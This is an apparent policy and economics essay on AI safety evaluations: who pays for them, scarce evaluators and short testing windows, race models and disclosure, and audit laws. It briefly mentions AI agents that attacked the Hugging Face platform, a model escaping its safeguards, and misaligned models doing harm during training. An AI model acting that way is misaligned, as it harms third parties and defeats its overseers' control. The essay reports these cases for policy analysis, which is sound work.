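Many results are useful for both safety and product decisions. Suppose that, in the first example, each holder also gains 1 from fixing a danger that the evaluation reveals. The result is then worth 1 + 2(1 − *m*) to each holder, and the industry's total gain peaks when 75% of developers have it. A single seller would charge 1.5 and leave a quarter of developers unaware of the danger. If fixing it were worth 2 or more to each developer, the seller would earn most by selling to everyone. These sums include only the developers' own gains. If the danger could also harm the public, the case for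 telling every developer is stronger.

Direction results can also be worth sharing if there is little crowding. Suppose that, in the first example, taking the same direction as everyone else cost a developer 1 instead of 4. A sole holder would gain 2, and each developer would gain 1.5 if they all knew. As long as this cost is less than 2, the industry's total gain is largest when everyone is informed. A market growing fast enough to absorb every entrant might meet this condition. If developers gain from being followed, sharing is even better. In the fishery model, more precise information of either kind always raises profits if boats gain from being close together.

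Developers can also avoid the paradox by coordinating. If all 100 developers in the first example know the result but only 75 follow the better direction, they earn 4.5 on average instead of 4. But the other 25 earn 2 less than the rest and would like to switch, so the 75 would have to compensate them, or the developers would have to take turns. Competition law may also forbid rivals to divide markets.

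Changing the rewards could have a similar effect. Nakajima considers a prize that a searcher gets only if nobody else opened the same box. If searchers settle on definite choices, they spread over the eight most likely boxes without a coordinator. This would be hard to do in a real industry, because someone would have to withhold the reward from two companies that succeeded at the same time. In financial markets, Pavan and colleagues find that a policy based only on prices and how much each trader buys or sells generally can't correct both how much information traders acquire and how they use it.

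Coordination is much easier inside a single company. A developer can tell all its research teams the result and still assign them to different ideas.

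## What happens when many developers need the same few evaluators

Telling one more developer about a hazard costs almost nothing and takes nothing from those who already know, but finding the hazard requires skilled staff, computing power and time with the model. While an evaluator spends these on one developer's model, other developers have to wait or get less testing. This testing congestion would persist even if evaluators published every result.

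### Why testing is scarce

Few organisations can do the work. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, put the number at a few dozen worldwide in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Most are small. METR, one of the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). More money does not quickly produce more evaluators. METR's recent job postings offered salaries of up to $503,000, yet Barnes still described its problem as a shortage of talent rather than money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

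Evaluators also can't easily replace one another. SecureBio (2026), a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, had three scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience question OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by hand for about 22 hours. A specialist in cyberattacks could not have done their work. Tests that draw on classified knowledge narrow the choice further because they need people with a security clearance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also suggests vetting evaluators who work inside a developer's offices.

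Releases also bunch together. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, as described in Qiaeru's *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). If two models released this close together each need two weeks with the same evaluation team, one developer has to wait or both get half the time, even if the team is free for the rest of the month.

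The supply of evaluators is growing. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, reported that SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025. But new kinds of work absorb some of the growth. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for a report published in November 2026, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Their combined 44 weeks of work is close to a full working year for one person. Anthropic has also said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, which could occupy more than a tenth of METR's staff.

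### Testing windows in 2026

In July 2026, some testers said they were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers. The developer limited the number of requests on that connection, so testers soon reached the cap and could not run large tests in time. Larger tests also need more computing power, which has become more expensive.

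*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing times that developers and evaluators have disclosed. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked some of its entries. The table shows a selection, plus NPR's figure for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
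| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 working days (6 calendar days) |

Some evaluators had short testing windows as early as 2024, and the windows have not shrunk steadily since. METR had about a week with some models in 2024 and early 2025, and later three weeks with GPT-5. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI gave testers days with new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. More recently, though, the AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 but only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and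 SecureBio had eight calendar days with GPT-5.5 but six with GPT-6 Astra. The collection leaves out tests whose length nobody disclosed, so it may not represent the industry.

All of these windows except METR's three weeks are much shorter than evaluators ask for. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that SecureBio helped to write, says that testing a substantially new system often takes at least 20 business days. The EU Code of Practice lists the same period as appropriate for most systemic risks. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. NPR reported that SecureBio then got four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

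### Too few evaluators or too little access

OpenAI decided how long SecureBio could use the model, so the four-day window is not in itself evidence that evaluators are scarce. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that short windows and limited access seemed to result from developers letting evaluators in voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. Some limits are better justified, because access can expose a model or company secrets to theft. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) consulted 39 experts on which security risks each kind of access creates.

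Each tester's requests on the shared connection leave less room for the others' because the developer caps the total. The developer could raise the cap by paying for more computing power. Hiring more evaluators under the same cap would make the crowding worse. If ten testers share a cap that five shared before, each can run half as many tests.

Sometimes evaluators are short of both access and staff. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control, spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that they also had more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. More staff would have helped with the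 reading but would not have given them more access.

Easing the shortage of access to models can create a shortage of evaluators. Suppose a team has 200 working days a year and developers give it four days with each model. It can test 50 models. If they gave it 20 days with each model and it used them all, it could test only ten. The laws and company pledges that call for more outside testing would also make evaluators scarcer.

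### A simple queue

A standard model of queues shows how quickly delays grow as a team gets busier. The figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose one team can test 26 models a year, so a test takes two weeks on average. If it receives *r* requests a year, the average time from request to result, in years, is

1/(26 − *r*)

A new request also delays those behind it, adding an average of *r*/(26 − *r*)² years to their combined wait.

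| Requests a year | Share of time the team is busy | Average time to a result | Waiting that one extra request adds for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 50% | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 20 | 77% | 8.7 weeks | 29 weeks |
| 24 | 92% | 26 weeks | 312 weeks |

At 20 requests a year, a developer that makes one more request waits 8.7 weeks and adds a combined 29 weeks to the waits of everyone later in the queue. It has no reason to count those 29 weeks when deciding whether to commission the test. Economists call this kind of delay to others a congestion externality.

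Delays build up even though the team has spare capacity over the year, because it can't use an idle week in March to run a test requested in September. The model assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, that the length of tests varies widely, that the team takes one model at a time in order of arrival, and that nobody gives up waiting. Its results are long-run averages, and a team with 24 requests a year would take years to settle at the average of 26 weeks. The average time at 20 requests would fall from 8.7 weeks to 5.3 if every test took exactly two weeks, and would rise if releases bunched together.

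Sharing a queue also shortens the wait. Suppose there are two such teams and 40 requests a year. Developers still wait 8.7 weeks on average if each team serves its own 20, but only 4.9 weeks if both teams take models from a joint queue. Specialisation prevents much of this gain, because a biology team can't take over a cyber test when it has a free week.

### When the release date does not move

Few developers would wait 26 weeks for an outside result. If the release date is fixed, the evaluator has to fit the test into the time left, so congestion makes tests less thorough rather than delaying them.

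In this invented example, a model has a 50% chance of having a particular flaw, and each day of testing has a 10% chance of finding it if it is there. An evaluation team has 20 working days before a group of releases and divides them equally among the developers that ask.

| Developers sharing the team | Days for each | Chance of finding a flaw that is there | Chance that a model with a clean result has the flaw |
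|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 88% | 11% |
| 2 | 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 4 | 5 | 41% | 37% |

Finding no flaw in five days of testing is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than finding none in 20. Suppose five companies use the same safeguard and rely on one published five-day test. If the safeguard has the flaw, there is a 59% chance that the test misses it and all five leave it in place. The clean result can also stop anyone from paying for a better test, because the question seems settled.

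Evaluators can sometimes find more flaws by dividing their time among several models. In this example, the team expects to find more by testing four models for five days each than by testing one for 20, because it finds more in the first days on a model than in the last. But if each test takes three days to set up, the team expects to find slightly more by testing only one model. Setup can take much longer for a new kind of test. According to the system card that miclchen quotes, Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop.

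Leaving out part of a test is more honest than rushing all of it, as long as readers know what is missing. In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio said it had not systematically tested whether users could get around the safeguards, so it was uncertain how well they would hold. It assessed the biological safeguards of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only after OpenAI had released it to a limited set of organisations. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio does not attribute the timing of this assessment to a lack of time, but the result shows that a test limited to capabilities can miss weak safeguards.

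SecureBio's policy is to publish how long it had with a model and, if that was not enough, how the lack of time probably affected its judgement of the risk. This helps people who read the full report, but not those who see only a score. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a correct conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks as the developer changes the system.

### Commissioning both helps and delays others

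In the commissioning game, developers pay for too few evaluations because they ignore what rivals learn from the results. When evaluators are congested, developers also ignore the delay that each evaluation they commission causes for others, which pushes them toward commissioning too many.

To compare the two effects, suppose again that five developers each value a fully public result at $4 million. If nobody else would have paid for the evaluation, the developer that commissions it gives the other four a benefit worth $16 million in total. Suppose also that each week of waiting costs a developer $200,000. An extra request then costs others $0.8 million in delays when the team receives 13 requests a year, $5.8 million when it receives 20, and $62 million when it receives 24. Others gain on balance until the team receives about 22 requests a year and lose beyond that, though the companies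 that benefit from the result may not be the ones that are delayed.

The balance also depends on what is being evaluated. A routine check of one company's latest model may teach rivals almost nothing, but it occupies the team for as long as research into a danger shared by all the companies' models. A busy evaluator therefore has more reason to decline the routine check.

Congestion can also make free-riding worse. If the developer in this example has to delay its release for 8.7 weeks while it waits for the result, the total cost of a $1 million evaluation rises to $2.7 million. With five developers, the chance that nobody commissions the evaluation then rises from 18% to 62%. Research that would help everyone may go undone while each developer still queues for checks that only it can use.

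### First come, price or risk

When an evaluator can't accept every request, it needs a rule for choosing. Suppose it has time for one test before three models come out. The first model is a minor update. Its developer would pay $200,000, and the test would prevent an expected $500,000 of harm. The second is a large company's new assistant. That company would pay $3 million, and the test would prevent an expected $4 million of harm. The third is a small company's model that is good at cyberattacks. That company would pay $1 million, but the test would prevent an expected $20 million of harm, most of it to the public.

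An evaluator that takes requests in order of arrival would test the minor update. This rule is simple and hard to manipulate in favour of a particular company, but it ignores danger. It also encourages developers to reserve places before they know whether they need them.

If the evaluator sold the place to the highest bidder, it would test the assistant. Charging can help manage a queue. At 20 requests a year, a charge of $5.8 million would make each developer pay for the delay it causes, so those with little to gain would withdraw or come at a quieter time. But developers would bid based on their own gains and losses, not the public's, and the richest could outbid the rest. Some evaluators, such as METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, and FAR.AI, which caps its income from them, could not use this rule.

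An evaluator that ranks requests by risk would test the cyber model, and that choice would prevent the most harm. But the evaluator has to estimate the danger before running the evaluation meant to measure it. Developers may also understate a danger to avoid scrutiny.

A short automated test can give a first estimate of which models are dangerous. Suppose a team has 52 weeks a year, a full test takes four weeks, and eight of the 40 models released that year are dangerous. If the team tests 13 models in order of arrival, it will reach two or three of the dangerous ones on average. If it instead spends half a week screening each of the 40, it has 32 weeks left for eight full tests. It could then test all eight dangerous models if the screening were perfect, and six if the screening missed a quarter of them.

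Developers could reduce the need for any of these rules by giving evaluators access earlier. Axios reported that Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that release is no longer the important barrier because a misaligned model can already do harm during training or internal testing. Testing during training would also spread the work over months when fewer developers are competing for the same team. But it would take more of evaluators' time overall if they had to test the finished model again before release.

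## How capability results change the speed and safety of a race

Testing during training would also show a developer sooner whether it is ahead of or behind its rivals. That knowledge can change how much safety it gives up for speed, and if something goes wrong, much of the harm may fall on people outside the industry. Researchers have modelled such races since at least 2013 and disagree about whether a race is safer when competitors know where they stand.

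### A race that the highest score always wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. It has four steps:

1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety, builds the AI first.
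4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The "enmity" *e* runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If *μ* is 2, the largest possible difference in capability counts twice as much as skipping every precaution.

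Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But its AI is also less safe in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

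*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if this is above 1.

If each team privately knows its own capability *x*, it chooses

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

again up to 1. Weak teams take the most risk because cutting corners is their best chance of winning.

If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety is *Δ*/*e*, up to 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would benefit from dropping enough precautions to overtake it.

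Publishing results makes a close race more dangerous and an uneven one safer. If two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2 have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.5, the winner chooses a safety of 0.8 when information is private, so the chance of disaster is 20%. When information is public, the winner's lead is only 0.1, so it chooses a safety of 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. If the capabilities are instead 1.2 and 0.2, the chance of disaster is 40% with private information and zero with public information, because the leader can take every precaution without being overtaken.

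### When more information raises the danger

Averaging over all possible capabilities, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (*μ*) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
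| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, having no information about capabilities is always safest, but public information about every team's capability can be safer than private information about one's own when enmity is low and capability matters little. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, this happens when *μ*, which measures how much capability matters, is below about 1.67. Their conclusion that danger increases the more teams know about their own and one another's capabilities is therefore too strong, as they acknowledge in the body of the paper.

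When capability matters a lot, private information is safer than public information. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is unlikely. With public information, the race is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close in capability.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research was close to the no-information case, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers now routinely evaluate their own models, so the choice is mostly between private and public information. But capability in Armstrong and colleagues' model means how good a team is at building AI, and a test score is only partial evidence of that. A developer with a high score today may have a weaker research programme than a rival that hasn't released its next model.

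### A race in which luck matters

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this model but changed how a race is won. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, such as powerful AI. As before, each has a random capability and chooses its safety, and its performance *k* is capability minus safety. But the better performer only has a better chance of winning. State 1 wins with probability

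*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718…, and *m* is the race's "decisiveness". If *m* is zero, the race is a coin toss. As *m* grows, the result approaches Armstrong and colleagues' rule that the highest score always wins.

The effect is easiest to see when both states know that they are equally capable. Solving the model for this case gives each a safety of 2/(*mη*), up to 1, where *η* is enmity. With an enmity of 0.9, the results are:

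| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 in performance | Safety of two equal rivals | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 | 63% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.22 | 78% |

Rivals that know they are equally capable may still be careful when luck helps decide the winner, because skipping precautions then improves their chances less. If the highest score always won, two equal rivals would drop every precaution.

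Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that having no information is always at least as safe as having private information. But they find public information safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and *μ* = 1.44, private information becomes safer when decisiveness exceeds about 6. Armstrong and colleagues found public information safer only when enmity was low enough. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, which makes a close race as dangerous as it can be.

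Whether developers should publish their capabilities depends partly on how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that decisiveness is hard to measure, but expect it to be low early in a technology's development and higher near the end. They point out that physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, the United States and Britain were more confident that a bomb was possible, and American scientists were concealing their results.

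Both models assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. That assumption fits AI badly, because developers that are behind also train and test powerful models. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, the race became more dangerous in all three information cases. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer, much as a developer underpays for an evaluation that also helps its rivals.

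### Publishing every capability finding

Publishing can also change what developers are racing for. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any one developer wipes out the future profits of all three.

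A developer accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the danger enough. For competing developers, the necessary reduction in the industry's cumulative hazard (its monthly rates of danger added up over the period) is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

*N* is the number of developers, and *r* is how much value profit loses if it comes a month later. *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value, and *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning the prize. The first term is *Nr* rather than *r* because each developer bears only its share of the danger it adds. With three developers, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 7.5% and *π* = 0.5, the required reduction is about 8.3% for each month of delay. Under a common rule for the whole industry, it would be only 0.25%.

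Now suppose that every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. They all work from the same frontier, so nobody can get ahead and there is no race. Each developer's research also brings forward progress and danger for everyone in the same proportion, so each developer weighs the two as the whole industry would. The necessary reduction falls to 0.25%, and developers slow to the pace that a common rule would set.

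| Conditions | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three competing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize no longer depends on speed, but findings stay private | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, or full and immediate publication | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set *κ* so that competing developers would choose to spend 50%, so the results are not forecasts. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule cuts it to 3.8%. Gan also assumes that pooling findings does not itself speed up research, so three developers that each spend 50% move the shared frontier no faster than one would alone. In practice they could avoid repeating one another's work, so publication might speed up progress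 until they cut their spending.

The findings in Gan's model are research results that improve AI, such as a new training method. Rivals can learn from an evaluation score how capable an AI system is, but not how to build one. Publishing scores therefore leaves developers on separate frontiers and still competing, as in the two earlier models. Gan's result supports sharing research, and would support publishing an evaluation only so far as the report reveals how the developer achieved the score.

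### When publication is late or incomplete

The result weakens if publication is late, because some of the reward for speed returns and gives developers a reason to race. On Gan's figures, if a developer publishes its findings after three months, and so finishes three months before two rivals that are level with each other, its chance of winning the prize rises from 33% to about 39%. A year's head start would raise it to 55%.

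A developer that publishes nothing could do even better. If the other two publish everything, it can combine their findings with its own and get ahead of both. Gan doesn't calculate this case but does consider one developer that slows down alone. If it cuts its capability research from 50% to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is just over a quarter of what all three would achieve by following the rule.

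Gan leaves out foreign rivals, though he notes that published findings would reach them too. If those rivals use the findings and publish nothing, developers at home still have someone to race against. Publication can also help attackers. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI releases, finds that a temporary gap in capability protects people better than a public release that raises everyone to the same level. This evidence is weak because the result depends on capability estimates from a panel of language models.

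### Publishing safety findings

Sharing a safety finding lets several developers correct the same danger, but it doesn't stop them from competing. Gan says that publishing safety findings would have different effects from publishing capability findings, but does not model the difference. In the closest calculation, every developer's safety research becomes 25% more productive. If developers didn't change their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But because a delay would now remove less danger, they raise their spending on capability research from 50% to 61%. This faster racing cancels about a quarter of the benefit, so the chance falls only to 66%.

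The same thing happens if every developer has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, although developers now put all of their remaining computing power into capability research. The public is safer than before in both cases, so the faster race is not a good reason to keep safety findings secret. But anyone who assumes that developers won't speed up in response will overestimate what a safety finding is worth.

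If a report on how a model escaped its safeguards also reveals a better way to build agents, the evaluator may be able to publish the fix for the safeguards without the method for building agents.

### How disclosure could help developers slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. But each company has to worry that the others will secretly press ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how disclosing capabilities could make mutual restraint easier to sustain.

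In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If capability gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can restrain each other by keeping pace with safety and threatening to race if the other does. The threat works less well when a company can hide its progress until it deploys a model. If safety advances at half of the companies' maximum speed and internal models stay hidden for six months, a company that starts racing gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices.

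How much openness matters depends on the danger. When the danger is low, no amount of openness will make the companies hold back. When it is high enough, they can sustain restraint even if their models stay hidden for a long time. In between, they can sustain restraint only if their models are revealed soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator such as METR, embedded in each company, could provide this openness. It would have to reveal what internal models can do, since a report published on release day comes too late. Even then, the companies might not hold back, because racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay in revealing models.

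Openness can also backfire. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that can't restart once they stop and are unsure whether their rival would ever stop. If they learn of each other's decisions very slowly, both may race until a disaster occurs. But when trust is moderate, somewhat faster news can make matters worse, because each company can then wait for the other to stop first. This is a war of attrition, like the one over who pays for an evaluation. If the news is fast enough, stopping becomes safe for both.

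Disclosure can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the competitor that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Unlike publishing test scores, such a pact gives the weaker side something in exchange for its restraint.

### Warning governments and correcting false fears

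A competitor that overestimates its rival may take unnecessary risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the "missile gap" between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only four.

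Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information about Soviet missiles might have prevented the race. They may be right, but learning the truth did not stop the build-up once it was under way, and the United States had over 1,000 missiles by 1965. The case also shows why a developer's own claims are a poor substitute for an outside evaluation. Khrushchev exaggerated in the hope that the United States would give up, but this had the opposite effect.

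Accurate information can start a race too. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, then sped up and launched its own satellite within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the Soviet lead in satellites, which was real but small enough to close. They chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

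A competitor that learns it is far behind doesn't always give up, either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a competitor won't use a risky technology unless it catches up if it is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap makes a race between bitter enemies more dangerous.

A government that receives a warning can require safeguards that no developer would adopt alone, even if the developer's rivals never see the result. Under the EU code, for example, the AI Office receives safety reports that the public may never see. The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues leave this option out because they include only competitors. Confidential reporting could give the public some of the protection that disclosure would, without revealing to close rivals how close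 they are. But a government may also respond to a warning by joining the race, as the United States did after Sputnik.

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that provides for outside auditors but, as Gan notes, does not require the companies to publish the audit results. Rivals therefore learn little from the accord about what each company's internal models can do. The accord also sets no limit on the speed of the race.

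### Evidence of how AI developers react

Developers sometimes change a release because of their own evaluation results. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These cases do not show that a company changed its plans because of a rival's result.

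None of the research described here establishes that a published evaluation led a rival to change its safeguards or release date in 2025 or 2026. Release timing doesn't establish it either. Anthropic and OpenAI launched major models two days apart in September 2026, but either company could have set its date long before, or hurried because of news of the other's launch rather than a test score. Internal schedules from before and after a rival published its results would be much better evidence, especially if they showed that a company had shortened its safety testing.

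## Ways of sharing the cost, and what each one fixes

Whether or not rivals react to an evaluation, developers may all wait for someone else to pay for it, even when the result would be worth far more to them than the cost. Companies, governments and researchers have proposed or adopted several ways to share the cost.

### A pooled fund

In the commissioning game, a test costs $1 million and its result is worth $4 million to each of five developers. If they wait for one another, each expects to gain $3 million. If they split the cost equally, each pays $200,000 and gains $3.8 million, and the test always goes ahead.

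A developer does better still by staying out if the other four proceed. They pay $250,000 each, and it gets the published answer free, gaining the full $4 million. If all five reason this way, the pool never forms.

One remedy is a rule that the pool forms only if every developer joins. A developer that refuses can then expect only the $3 million it would get without a pool, which is $800,000 less than it would get by joining. But the rule is hard to enforce, because if one developer refuses, the other four would each get $3.75 million from a smaller pool and only $3 million without one. The developer that refuses can therefore expect them to go ahead without it. The rule also gives every developer a veto, which it could use to bargain for a lower contribution.

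The pool could instead give its members the full report and outsiders only a summary. Staying out is then the better choice only if the summary is worth more than 95% as much as the report. A pool could therefore publish most of what it learns and still attract members, although an outsider without the missing details might leave its customers exposed to a danger.

In Tech Policy Press in 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a common fund to which companies would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, so the fund would grow with the industry's spending. They put each top company's contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million, so five companies would raise between $50 million and $250 million. For comparison, METR's recent commitments came to about $71 million.

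Under the plan, the fund would choose and pay the assessors, so no assessor would depend on a particular developer for its fee. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to reduce antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. The Frontier Model Forum could bring the first members together and provide the initial money. Assessors would have to rotate between companies and would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

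Koivula and Tlaie compare their fund to the German inspection associations known as TÜV. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. This is an encouraging precedent for sharing the cost of testing for hazards, since a factory owner loses little when a neighbour's boiler becomes safer too.

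A voluntary fund still has to persuade companies to contribute. A compulsory levy would solve that problem, and Brundage and colleagues list levies and regulator-run pools among the possible ways to pay auditors. They don't recommend any one option because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Money alone won't give assessors access to an unreleased model or quickly increase the number of qualified people. But a fund could assign the available testers to the most dangerous models instead of those whose developers pay most.

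### Why pooling suits hazard results

Pooling works for hazard results because members lose nothing when their rivals correct the same danger, but they can lose money when rivals act on the same direction result. In the earlier example, a new service would bring in $30 million in total and cost each developer $6 million to enter. Suppose a $1 million test can show whether models are ready for it.

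If models are ready and one developer pays for the test and enters alone, it makes $23 million after all its costs. If five developers split the cost of the test, learn the result and all enter, they share the $30 million but spend $30 million entering, so each loses the $200,000 it paid for the test. A developer that already has the result would give up as much as $24 million by sharing it. This figure leaves out the cost of the test because the developer can't recover that money whether or not it shares.

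The other developers can't fix this by compensating the one that shared its result, because when all five enter, they make no profit between them. They could agree that only one will enter and split its $24 million profit among all five, leaving each with $4.6 million after paying for the test. But competition law may forbid such an agreement, and customers could be worse off with only one supplier.

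A fund's members will probably support research into shared dangers more than tests of which products will sell. They may also steer the fund away from questions whose answers would reveal their plans.

When an evaluation produces both hazard findings and commercial findings, the fund could share the hazard findings with every developer and withhold the commercial ones. This won't work if a single score reveals both, and a developer that expects to profit from the score may prefer to pay the whole cost itself.

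### Legal duties to be audited

A law can stop developers from waiting by requiring each one to commission an assessment. In 2026, Illinois adopted this requirement for large developers, while California passed two laws about auditors. The EU Code of Practice already required assessments from its signatories.

| Rule | Main requirement | Who pays | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly independent audit of each large developer, from 2028 | The developer | The public gets a summary and a redacted report |
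| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation of signatories' most advanced models | The developer has to arrange it, so it would normally bear the cost | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary |
| California SB 813 | State criteria for approved auditors by 2028, with no duty to hire one | A developer that chooses to hire one | No duty to publish findings |
| California AB 1405 | Registration of AI auditors, compulsory from 2029 | Auditors pay a registration fee | The audited company |

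Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed a law in July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The details here come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that had passed its first chamber. It requires audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must give auditors unredacted versions of the documents they publish under the law. A developer then has 30 days to publish the audit report, but may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

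The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, including the requirement to follow its own safety framework, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor does not have to test the model. Auditors could therefore find that five companies follow their procedures without discovering a danger that all their models share. Rivals may learn something about good controls from the published reports, but the law does not fund new tests.

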